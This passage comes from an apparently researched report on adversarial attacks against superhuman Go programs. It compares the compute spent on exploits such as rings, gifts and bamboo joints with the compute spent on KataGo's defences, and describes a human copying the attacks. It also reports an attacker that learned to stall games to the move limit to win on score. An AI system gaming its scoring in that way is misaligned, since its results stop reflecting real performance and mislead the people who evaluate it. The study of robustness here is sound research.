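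Predicting the victim's moves more accurately would require far more queries. The researchers looked at the nine games that the attacker lost to KataGo with a million visits per move. In five, the attacker had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. They replayed these positions and let the attacker simulate some of the victim's search instead of assuming that the victim doesn't search. Simulating 10 visits corrected the mistake in two of the positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 visits in all five. They estimate that simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits per move to the attacker's search, still far fewer than the victim's million.

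The number of queries over the whole training run is harder to estimate. The attacker trained on a mixture of board sizes, with an average area about three quarters that of the full board. If game length is proportional to board area, the victim made about 135 million moves in training. The attacker's predictions would then total about 40 billion queries, not counting the victim's searches in the later stages. Some of these queries went to small, early networks that take far fewer operations to run than Latest.

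### Other programs and another attack

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished attacker, without further training, against two programs it had never played: ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits per move, and Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, with up to 40,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against Latest with 128 visits. Latest surpasses the best humans at about that number of visits, so both programs are probably superhuman.

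| Victim | Games won by the attacker | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3 to 12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1 to 8% |

These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and the attacker plays like a beginner. The attacker also predicted its opponents' moves poorly, because its search still simulated KataGo's replies. The results therefore understate what an attacker trained against either program could do. People have since beaten both programs with the same trick, which suggests that both share KataGo's weakness and that the win rates are low mainly because the search simulated the wrong opponent.

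Transferring the attack to a new victim requires no extra training, and the attacker needs only the victim's moves. But training the adversary against KataGo first took 2,223 GPU-days, and a fair compute ratio would include them. Wang and colleagues do not give the training compute of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo on the same scale, so the ratio remains unknown.

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a non-public replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their method generalises an earlier one for poker, replacing its simple hand-made rule for judging positions with reinforcement learning and search. As in the attacks on KataGo, the attacker's search uses the victim's own network to predict the victim's moves, and the victim searches more deeply as training goes on. The attacker won 90 percent of games against the replica without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits.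 Nobody has tested the replica against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of comparisons with other programs. Depending on the chain, it ranks anywhere from the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. Wang and colleagues compare the two attacks' win rates and playing strength but do not cover the compute that Timbers and colleagues used, so this attack has no compute ratio to compare with the 14 percent.

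## Attacking Go programs trained to resist the exploit

KataGo was still in training when Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, so its developer could respond by training it to handle ring-shaped groups. This soon worked against the original attacker. It is harder to say whether it increased the compute needed to beat KataGo, because an attacker can train further too.

### KataGo's own defence

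In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer changed the public training run so that about 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He picked the positions by hand from the games of Wang and colleagues' attacker and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group had a different number of liberties. As Go players online found other forms of the attack, he added those too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent. In total, KataGo starts about 14 percent of its self-play games from unusual positions of all kinds.

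This small amount of training stopped the original attacker, though it took months. The attacker had won all 50 of its games against the last network before the change, which played with 200 visits. Against a 60-block network from May 2023, it won 5.9 percent of 2,000 games when KataGo did not search and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, first against an earlier hardened network and then against the one from May 2023, with up to 2,048 visits. After another 1,154.9 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. With 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 (17.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 33 percent). It still won by capturing rings, but in the game Wang and colleagues show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

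The defence increased the compute needed to win. Training an attacker from scratch for 1,206 GPU-days had produced a 94 percent win rate against the undefended Latest with 4,096 visits. Against the defended program, a similar amount of training on top of the original 2,223 GPU-days produced half that win rate. The attacker also became weaker against Latest, with its win rate falling from 97.3 to 55.8 percent.

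Wang and colleagues extended the training curve by eye and guessed that a win rate above 90 percent might take about 10,000 GPU-days. That is 39 percent of the 25,888 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the May 2023 network, or 47 percent if the original attacker's training counts too. The guess rests on one run that crashed twice. After one crash, the attacker trained repeatedly on the same data, and its win rate became temporarily unstable. The run ended because of a conference deadline, not because the attacker had stopped improving. Still, Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that training KataGo much longer to resist the exploit could make exploiting it take an impractical amount of compute.

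### Narrow rings and gifts

Tseng and colleagues tested this idea on the strongest KataGo network from December 2023. Since the defence began, it had trained on 3.3 times as much data as the network from May. It has 18 blocks of a newer design, which plays better than the older 40- and 60-block networks for the same compute. They estimate that it is stronger than the best human players at about 64 visits or more.

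Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network, replacing its opponent with a newer KataGo network about once a week. After 1,098 more GPU-days, the attacker won 91 percent of games against the December network with 512 visits, 65 percent with 4,096 visits and 27 percent with 65,536. Unlike the original attacker, it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the defence left fewer working versions of the attack, which pushed the attacker into a narrow one.

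In another attempt, the researchers started from an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned to use rings. This version had taken just 164 GPU-days to train and could beat Latest only when Latest did not search. They hoped an unspecialised starting point would lead to a new trick, and it did.

The new trick relies on two rules of play in Go. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The positional superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker prepares a group in KataGo's territory that has too few eyes and should be captured. KataGo then needlessly places a stone next to one of its own stones there, and the attacker captures both by playing a single stone. Superko prevents KataGo from immediately capturing that stone in return, because doing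 so would recreate an earlier position. The attacker uses the delay to make a second eye, which saves the group.

FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, a page of sample games, describes a typical case. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. On move 206, KataGo offered the attacker two stones, which was harmless at that point, and it repeated the offer several times. The same kind of offer revived a whole group of the attacker's stones on move 344 and another on the other side of the board on move 366. The attacker won by 10.5 points. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

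The gift attacker won 91 percent of games against the December network with 512 visits. The first version of the paper also gives 75 percent in places, but the revised version and FAR AI's page both give 91. Training the attacker took 1,697 GPU-days on top of the 164 it inherited, for a total of 1,861, or 5.6 percent of the 33,482 GPU-days used to train the victim.

Some of that compute went into a stretch of training in which the attacker learned to stall. Training games were stopped at 900 moves and scored as the board stood. The attacker learned to prolong games with long fights over recaptures, until 59 percent of them reached the limit. The researchers worried that it was winning games it would have lost had play continued. They began to count games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share to 22 percent. They then penalized these games more than ordinary losses, and the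 stalling stopped.

The gift attack's win rate falls quickly when KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. The attack wins no games against Latest, even when Latest uses only four visits. But KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the attacker had probably specialised in setting up those positions against one opponent.

At 512 visits, the victim searched slightly less than the attacker, which used 600, so the attacker might have won simply by looking further ahead. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the attacker's search. The gift attacker and two others from the same paper, described below, still won between 13 and 29 percent of games with no search and between 55 and 91 percent with 64 visits.

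### A cheaper attack on a better-defended network

After Tseng and colleagues disclosed both attacks, KataGo's developer added positions from them to KataGo's training in early 2024. By May 2024, the narrow-ring attacker's win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent. The gift attacker lost all 200 games against KataGo with 512 visits. The narrow-ring attacker's win rate fell faster than the original attacker's had after the first change.

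Yet the next attack needed less training than either earlier attack on KataGo's hardened networks. Tseng and colleagues started again from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It learned to build unusually large rings and, according to FAR AI, won 56 percent of games against KataGo with 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped the run, because training against such deep search had come to require a lot of compute.

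The big-ring attacker also beat the December 2023 network, which it had never faced in training, in 35 percent of games with 65,536 visits. The narrow-ring attacker had won 27 percent after 1,098 GPU-days of training against that family of networks. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the December network was harder to exploit. They think two things slowed the earlier run: its long sequence of opponents, and bad luck in settling on a shape that was difficult to improve.

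The extra compute per attack fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then to 293, while the attackers' results against deep search improved. This shows that someone who already has a strong attacker may be able to adapt it with little extra compute. It is poor evidence that KataGo's defence had become useless, because the big-ring attacker inherited 3,378 GPU-days of earlier training.

### Why 19 percent became 8 percent

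The first version of the paper, from June 2024, states that the renewed cyclic attack took 19 percent of the compute used for the defence, but the January 2025 revision gives 8 percent.

For the first version, the ratio is probably all training since the original cyclic attack (1,155 + 1,098 = 2,253 GPU-days) divided by the difference between the December 2023 network and Latest (33,482 − 21,681 = 11,801), which gives 19.1 percent. The revision adds the big-ring attack on the May 2024 network, for which the corresponding numerator is 1,155 + 293 = 1,448. The denominator that fits is KataGo's training since the last network before the defence. That network took 23,099 GPU-days by Tseng and colleagues' formula. Subtracting this from their total of 41,511 for the May 2024 network leaves 18,412, and the ratio is 7.9 percent.

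If this reconstruction is right, the ratio fell mainly because the newer attack used less compute and its victim had trained for longer. Using the later starting point for both would make the older attack's ratio 22 percent. Both calculations include the training that adapted the attacker to hardened networks but leave out the original attacker's 2,223 GPU-days of training.

The total for the May 2024 network also looks too high. Tseng and colleagues estimate the cost of a KataGo network from *D*, the number of positions it has trained on. For networks with more than 3.211 billion, their formula is

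cost = 6,730 + [1.25 × (3.211 billion − 1.229 billion) + 1.75 × (*D* − 3.211 billion)] × 5,451 / 0.761 billion

KataGo's third major run took 6,730 GPU-days, of which the last 0.761 billion positions took 5,451. The factors 1.25 and 1.75 allow for deeper search in the public run, where search depth increased again in March 2023. The formula reproduces the paper's totals for May and December 2023. For May 2024, with 4.317 billion positions, it gives about 38,300 GPU-days instead of the paper's 41,511, which would raise the 8 percent to 9.5 percent.

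A larger problem is that nearly all of those 18,412 GPU-days were ordinary self-play, which KataGo would have done anyway. If 0.3 percent of the games started from cyclic positions, and these used as much compute as other games, the defence itself took about 55 GPU-days. The attackers' 1,448 GPU-days would then be about 26 times the compute used for the defence.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

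Tseng and colleagues also trained both sides against each other, which let them measure the training compute directly. They began with Latest as the victim and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim trained against the current attacker until the victim's win rate stopped rising, and then the attacker trained against the improved victim.

The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and 82 percent against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. It learned only from its own moves in the games against the attacker, so these games supplied about 10 percent of its data. This is a far larger share than in KataGo's public run, which used selected positions instead of games against the attacker. The victim's search used 300 visits per move and the attacker's used 600.

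| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Deepest victim search while the attacker trained, visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it trained on, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. In the first round, the win rate stopped rising after 14 GPU-days, but training continued for another 47 in an attempt to reach 100 percent. Most victims never did, even though a novice can beat the original attacker.

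Each new attacker won with a variation on the ring. One put a very large group inside it, some built the inner group around recapture fights, and the last used a small diamond of stones. A person would see these as the same trick. Someone who knows how to stop one needs to learn little more to stop the others, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

The training also weakened the program's play somewhat. With 4,096 visits on each side, the victim from round nine lost 66 percent of its games to Latest, but it remained far stronger than any human.

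### Attacking the final victim

The attacker from round nine won 59 percent of games against the final victim with 4,096 visits and 42 percent with 65,536. Counting everything it inherited, its training took 7,337 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues compare this with a total for the victim that includes the attackers it learned from:

21,681 (Latest) + 282 (defence) + 2,223 (original attacker) + 4,110 (attackers from rounds one to eight) = 28,296

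This gives a ratio of 26 percent. Both totals include the compute for the original attacker and the attackers from rounds one to eight, because the final attacker descends from the same agents that trained the victim. Without that compute, the victim's total is 21,963 GPU-days and the attacker's is 1,005, all from its last round, for a ratio of 4.6 percent. If only the attacker's total includes it, the ratio is 33 percent.

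An attacker that took no part in the earlier rounds of training is a fairer test of the defence. Tseng and colleagues trained one from the same early version that led to the gift attack, without letting it practise on the victims from those rounds. After 500 GPU-days, it won more than 60 percent of games against the final victim with 256 visits. After 1,401 GPU-days, including the inherited 164, it won 81 percent against the victim with 512 visits. That is just under 5 percent of the victim's 28,296 GPU-days of training, although an appendix to the revised paper gives 6 percent.

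This attacker keeps many of its stones in danger of capture and gets the victim to join parts of its ring with *bamboo joints*, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The joint is normally very safe because if the opponent plays on one point of the gap, the owner can connect at the other. At the end, the attacker threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it. This uses up one of the ring's last liberties, so the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move.

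However, this attacker won only 4 percent of games against the victim with 4,096 visits. With a similar amount of training, the original attacker had won 94 percent against Latest at the same number of visits. The defence therefore considerably increased the training needed to beat victims that search deeply, though apparently not those that search little.

Another attacker, trained for 211 more GPU-days from the fully trained cyclic one, had similar limits, winning 91 percent of games against the victim with 512 visits but 5 percent with 4,096. It opens by passing several times. As White, the victim could pass in reply and win at once because of the extra points for playing second, but a setting stops KataGo from passing early. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker would have found another form of the ring attack if the setting had been off in training.

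The researchers could not tell how much more training these attackers would need to beat the victim when it uses deep search. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly, so an attack may still improve after its training curve goes flat. The effect of the starting point is also hard to predict. When the researchers started an attacker from a copy of Latest's weights, its win rate against Latest did not improve in 50 million training steps.

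### Eighteen to one

Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 / 282 ≈ 18 times as much compute as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues still see "an offense-defense balance favoring attackers", because none of their defences could cover all possible attacks, or even all forms of the ring attack. A defender also has to prepare for tricks such as the gift, because an attacker needs only one that works. All the attacks on KataGo's networks and on the final victim used a small or moderate fraction of the victim's total training compute.

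The defender in this contest also had to supply the compute for both sides, because the victim could not practise against an attack until someone had found it. Finding attacks took most of that compute. Hardening the victim took 6,615 GPU-days, including the original attacker's training, and only 282 of them went into training the victim. An attacker from outside the contest then used 1,401 GPU-days to find a new way to beat the hardened victim at 512 visits.

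The ratio of 18 depends on decisions the researchers made during the contest. They stopped several attackers because of the budget, so the attackers from rounds five to eight never trained against a victim with more than 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues doubt that training against such weak attackers improved the victims much. They estimate that 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days in round four were unnecessary, because the attacker used them to train against an intermediate version of the victim. The total for the first round also assumes an efficient set-up, and with the 703 GPU-days it actually used, the ratio would be nearly 20. The ratio also includes the last attacker, which no victim trained against. Replacing it with the original cyclic attacker, which the first victim did train against, raises the ratio to about 22. Under all of these changes, attack still takes more compute than defence in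 this set-up, but this finding covers one method of attack, and a more efficient method would lower the ratio.

Tseng and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that defending against a fixed attack takes only about 30 GPU-days. If producing attacks took less compute, the victim could train against many more of them, and a large enough collection might cover the whole range of attacks. They also suggest training methods that help a victim generalise from a few attacks, and keeping a varied population of opponents. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while people attack it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

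They also use a standard of robustness that does not depend on compute. A program meets it if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. An observer who knows everything chooses the moment, but the person gets no hint about what will happen. None of the hardened programs comes close to meeting this standard. An amateur could counter the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, and the gift attack by not offering the gift.

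Extra search does not protect the programs much either. Tseng and colleagues found that the programs needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves.

### A Go program built on a transformer

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether the ring weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and relates distant ones directly. The program learned from its own games, so it could not copy the weakness from KataGo's games.

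Training used 1,247 GPU-days, but the researchers ran the network at a needlessly high numerical precision. They estimated that an efficient run would have taken 563 GPU-days, less than 3 percent of Latest's training compute.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network of similar strength. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it falls just short of the strongest human rating in history with 32,768 search visits and passes it with 65,536. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, its opponent used an opening that early versions of KataGo had also played badly.

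Without any training against the transformer, the original cyclic attacker won 2.5 percent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. That rate is low, but the attacker loses to beginners and would be expected to win no games. After 409 more GPU-days of training (711 in reality), it won 78 percent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

The same attacker also beat a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained in the same way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they got stronger. The transformer reached a somewhat higher playing strength before the original attacker could beat it, which suggests that the architecture helps only a little, if at all.

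A shortage of layers probably does not explain the result. The attacker still won on 13 by 13 boards, where the transformer's 16 layers might be expected to follow a ring more easily. On an even smaller board, the researchers constructed a position with a ring in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate correctly fell to 1.7 percent.

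This experiment differs from the others in that the attacker used nearly five times as much compute as the victim, including the compute for the original attack. It shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, but it does not show that a lightly trained program can be exploited from scratch with little compute.

### What each ratio includes

The table gives the ratios with and without the attacker's inherited training. The KataGo totals cover all training since the start of the third major run, and the totals for the nine-round victim also include the training of the attackers it learned from.

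| Attack | Victim's visits | Win rate | Victim's total, GPU-days | Inherited weights counted | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed cyclic attack, KataGo of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 25,888 | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| Narrow rings, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 33,482 | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Gift, KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 33,482 | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Big rings, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 41,511 | 8.8% | 0.7% |
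| Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 28,296 | 25.9% | 3.6% |
| Bamboo joints, nine-round victim | 512 | 81% | 28,296 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Opening passes, nine-round victim | 512 | 91% | 28,296 | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Cyclic attack on the transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 563 | 467% | 73% |

The column without inherited weights applies to someone who can download an earlier attacker, and the other column to someone who has to start from nothing. The attacks that work against deep search all started from an attacker that could already beat some strong program with deep search. The gift and bamboo-joint attackers started from the early version and did not get past moderate search. Tseng and colleagues suggest the starting point as one possible reason, but the attacker that opens by passing is an exception, since it started from the fully trained cyclic attacker and still failed at 4,096 visits.

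### Newer KataGo networks

In May 2024, KataGo's developer began releasing 28-block networks that were stronger than the 18-block network the big-ring attacker beat. Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because that would have required merging a newer version of KataGo into their modified code. The public training run has continued since then, so the compute figures in the table apply to versions that KataGo's users have been able to replace.

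## Human players who use the exploits

Training the original cyclic attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, but people can use its exploit without repeating that training. The attacker's games are public, and a person who understands them can try the exploit by hand. The compute ratio therefore covers only the discovery of the exploit, not the effort a person needs to learn it.

### Fourteen wins in fifteen games

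Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, analysed the attacker's games for Wang and colleagues. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates him at about amateur 6 dan, which it compares to an international master in chess. Players much stronger than Pelrine, including top professionals, normally lose to KataGo.

Pelrine learned the ring attack from the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a bot on the KGS server that ran a custom version of KataGo. The bot had no connection to the researchers and was the strongest available on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99.8 percent). According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he also captured the ring in the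 game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins, and won each time. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* reported the 14 wins as wins over KataGo, without mentioning that the bot was a custom version. The bot may also have been running an older network. KataGo's developer had recently begun training the program on ring positions, and a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19 supposed, in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that the KGS bots did not have the new networks yet.

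Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. He played against a newly released KataGo network that its developer had trained for a tournament and that was probably at least as strong as Latest. Wang and colleagues show one win against each program but do not report how many games he played at this setting, so his win rate is unknown. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits (67 percent, with an interval of about 30 to 93 percent).

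The trained attacker had won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero. That result is not directly comparable with Pelrine's because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the attacker. But Pelrine also had an advantage, because the attacker's search kept predicting KataGo's replies, whereas a person can watch how Leela Zero plays and adjust.

### What the attack looks like when a person plays it

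In every game, Pelrine roughly followed the trained attacker's plan of letting the program surround a small inner group and then encircling the resulting ring. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout for the capture to decide the result. In the game he lost to JBXKata005, he carried out the plan but did not hold enough of the rest of the board.

In Pelrine's win against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, so it could complete the ring without blundering. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

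Leela Zero had a better chance to escape. At move 95, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to try to encircle the ring. He had completed the encirclement by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups. Instead, it lost the ring and resigned at move 199.

The nine-stone handicap made the first step slightly harder, because the bot's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. His encirclement also had many defects. At move 141, the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but by move 227 it had lost the group and resigned.

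Pelrine's traps could also go unnoticed for a long time. In one of his even games against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving at move 189, although it still had several liberties. He captured it 48 moves later, at move 237. In the trained attacker's games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the same delay averaged 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues counted the attacker's delays more strictly, using the fastest possible capture, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

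Long delays matter because search catches many short traps. Wang and colleagues let KataGo search ten losing positions again, and with 100,000 visits, the amount it used against Pelrine, it chose a winning move in five. They also tested six positions in which the last chance to save the ring came only three moves before its capture. Of these, 100,000 visits were enough in two and 500,000 in five, while the sixth took more than a million.

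Pelrine needed much less access to the victim than the trained attacker did. His published games lasted about 200 to 240 moves, so he saw only 100 to 120 replies from the program in each. The attacker runs the victim's network tens of thousands of times per game to predict its replies, whereas a person has to rely on judgment.

### How much study it took

Wang and colleagues do not report how long Pelrine studied or how many practice games he lost before his first win. According to PC Gamer's account of his Financial Times interview, he considered the method neither trivial nor very difficult to learn.

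For the paper, he analyzed how the attacker's strategy changed during training, using five games against each of four victims at about ten points in the run. That makes about 200 games, compared with the roughly one million that the attacker played in training, and gives a rough idea of how much material he had. Some of the 200 are early games from before the attacker used rings. He may have needed only a few of the games to learn the trick, or he may have needed others not included in the paper.

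Pelrine also had years of experience at ordinary Go, so he already knew how to count liberties, keep a surrounding group alive and judge who was ahead. He resembles an attacker that starts from older weights, since most of the training happened earlier and for another purpose. But there is no sensible way to convert years of human practice into GPU-days.

The ratio for Pelrine's wins would be zero if it counted only the training compute he needed. It would be about 14 percent, the original attacker's ratio against Latest, if it counted all the compute used to discover the attack. Neither figure would describe the next person to learn the attack very well, because the compute used for discovery is the same however many players use it.

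### Other players and other programs

Other people have reproduced the attack independently. Wang and colleagues list human wins against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (another Go program that learned by self-play) and FineArt (a closed-source program by the Chinese company Tencent). Outsiders cannot run FineArt's network on positions of their choice, so they could not easily train an attacker against it as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, but a person only needs to play against it. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an exploit on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

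They do not report how strong these players were. The only clue is in RobertJasiek's thread, where the same forum member mentions that a player ranked 5 kyu on another Go server had reported a successful attack about two months earlier. Amateur ranks count down from around 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. A 5-kyu player is about ten ranks below Pelrine, allowing for differences between ranking systems, and would normally need a large handicap to play an even game against him. The report is second-hand, covers a single player, and omits how much search the program used.

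*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is more cautious, describing the ring attack as a method for strong amateurs that its readers probably could not carry out themselves. The few known cases fit either view. Pelrine's results show that a strong amateur can win reliably, while a win by a 5-kyu player would show only that a weaker player can sometimes succeed.

### Why a novice can beat the attacker but may not be able to copy it

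The cyclic attacker lost to a novice on the research team and ranked as a beginner on KGS, but these results don't show that a beginner could carry out the attack.

Beating the attacker is much easier than carrying out its attack. The defender only has to capture the stones inside the ring in time, which Tseng and colleagues consider trivial for an amateur because those stones have few liberties and cannot be defended. Even needless defensive moves sometimes save the ring, as they did for checkpoint 39.

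A player using the attack must build a ring without being able to force every move, keep the surrounding groups alive, and avoid losing too much elsewhere. The trained attacker can do this, although it plays ordinary Go poorly, because it has practised against KataGo in about a million games and can predict KataGo's replies. A human novice has neither advantage. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report a novice carrying out the attack.

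### Copying the attacks on hardened programs

KataGo's developer expected people to be able to get around his first defence. He wrote in the forum thread that the latest 60-block network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the ring's capture, so a player who made the capture inevitable much further in advance could probably still win. He expected later networks to recognise the danger earlier, as they learned first from positions near the end of the game and then from earlier ones.

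Tseng and colleagues later tested how well a person could copy the new attacks they had trained against defended programs. Pelrine again studied the games and then played without computer help. The table compares his results with those of the trained attackers. Its training column leaves out the compute used to train inherited weights.

| Attack | Attacker's new training, GPU-days | Attacker's result | Pelrine's result |
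|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, KataGo of December 2023 | about 1,700 | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit, failed at 256 and 512 |
| Narrow rings, KataGo of December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
| Big rings, KataGo of May 2024 | 293 | 56% at 65,536 visits | Won at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, against the December 2023 network |
| Rings against the transformer | 409 | 78% at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits |

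The two attacks that took the least new training were also the easiest for him to copy. This may be a coincidence, since the attackers started from different weights and there are only four cases.

The attack on the transformer was the easiest. Pelrine used an inner group similar to those in the original attacker's wins against the same program. He also made sure the stones surrounding the ring had many liberties, so the transformer would have had to detect the threat early to escape.

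The big rings were fairly easy too. The inner group had to be large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other groups. Pelrine tested this attack on the December 2023 network to compare it with the narrow-ring attack, so the table does not show how he would have done against the May 2024 network.

The narrow-ring attack was the hardest ring attack to win with. It needs several distinctive shapes together, and it often failed even when Pelrine built them carefully. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. Tseng and colleagues think this made KataGo less likely to search the continuations that threatened the ring. KataGo also chose the losing move in that position with 4,096 visits, so the plan might work against a stronger setting.

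The trained attacker does not appear to use such double threats. It may exploit subtler weaknesses that are easier to find with access to the victim's network, or its strategy may contain something that Pelrine missed. Either way, he added an idea of his own to make the attack work.

### Why the gift was hard to use by hand

Pelrine could easily make KataGo offer the gift, which lets the attacker save a dead group by capturing two stones. He found it harder to keep the game close enough for the mistake to change the winner, and managed this only when KataGo did not search.

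Tseng and colleagues think the attack requires two conditions that conflict. KataGo's search must rate the gift above moves elsewhere on the board, but must not go far enough past the gift to find that it loses. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of them. If there are none, its search will assume that the attacker accepts the gift and will examine the moves that follow.

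A ring attack is easier to adapt to deeper search because the attacker can hide the danger further ahead while playing mostly in one area. In the gift attacks seen so far, the loss always follows after the same small number of moves. A gift attack also requires the player to balance how attractive moves are across the whole board. The trained attacker can do this more precisely than a person, but it too starts to fail quickly above about 1,024 visits.

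Tseng and colleagues do not report anyone trying to copy the bamboo-joint attack, the attack that opens with passes, or the attacks developed during the nine rounds of training. Wang and colleagues also do not report anyone using the original passing attack, which would have little practical value.

### Weaknesses people found without a trained attacker

KataGo's developer recalled in the forum thread that people had first found the ring misjudgment in about 2020 or 2021, well before the attack, although the Financial Times described the weakness as previously unknown. He wrote that he had then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, and found the same mistake in all of them.

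The attacker may have contributed under either account. Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had exploited the weakness before, even though many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019. A player who knows that a program misjudges a certain kind of position still has to get the program into such a position and capture the ring before its search finds a way out. The attacker's 2,223 GPU-days of training produced a demonstration of how to do this over a whole game.

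The developer's account also shows that people can learn a lot about a weakness without training an attacker. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so a person can change a position one stone at a time and see which groups the network predicts will survive. In many such tests, the developer found large errors when a connection closed a group into a ring, but not when a group merely surrounded other stones. When RobertJasiek asked how he could know what the network had learned, the developer replied that his explanation was unproven but supported by these tests and some direct inspection of the network.

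The Go players who later found other forms of the ring attack online also needed no training compute, but a position that KataGo misjudges is not in itself a complete method for winning.

The transformer lost one of its three games against professionals because of a different weakness. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner sequence. The transformer misplayed it, Li gained a large early lead, and the program never caught up. When Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer, they did not have the positions that had corrected the same weakness in KataGo.

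Li's win required no attacker, but it is weaker evidence of an exploit than Pelrine's results because he might have won without the opening. He was a professional playing a transformer of roughly top human strength, in a fast game with five minutes of basic time per player. The researchers asked him to avoid the opening in the second game, and the transformer won.

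## The ratios and victim queries compared

A person can copy an exploit by hand without training compute, but someone first has to train the attacker that finds it. The table compares each attacker's training with its victim's.

Compute in the Go rows is in V100 GPU-days. All the KataGo totals follow the estimates of Tseng and colleagues, so Latest counts as 21,681 GPU-days rather than the lower bound of 15,881. An attacker's total includes the compute used to train any weights it inherited, shown in brackets. The last column gives the number of moves the victim made during the attacker's new training, and the Go figures are estimates. M stands for million, and a cell is empty where the researchers did not report the figure.

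| Attack and victim | Victim's strength | Victim's training | Attacker's training (inherited part) | Ratio | Win rate and conditions | Access to the victim | Victim's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, simulated robots | Below human | 680–1,360M steps | 20M steps | 1.5–2.9% | 86% in You Shall Not Pass, best of five runs | Moves | 20M |
| Attack of Wu and colleagues, same robots | Below human | 680–1,360M steps | 11M steps | 0.8–1.6% | 50% in You Shall Not Pass, average of eight runs | Moves and inputs | 11M |
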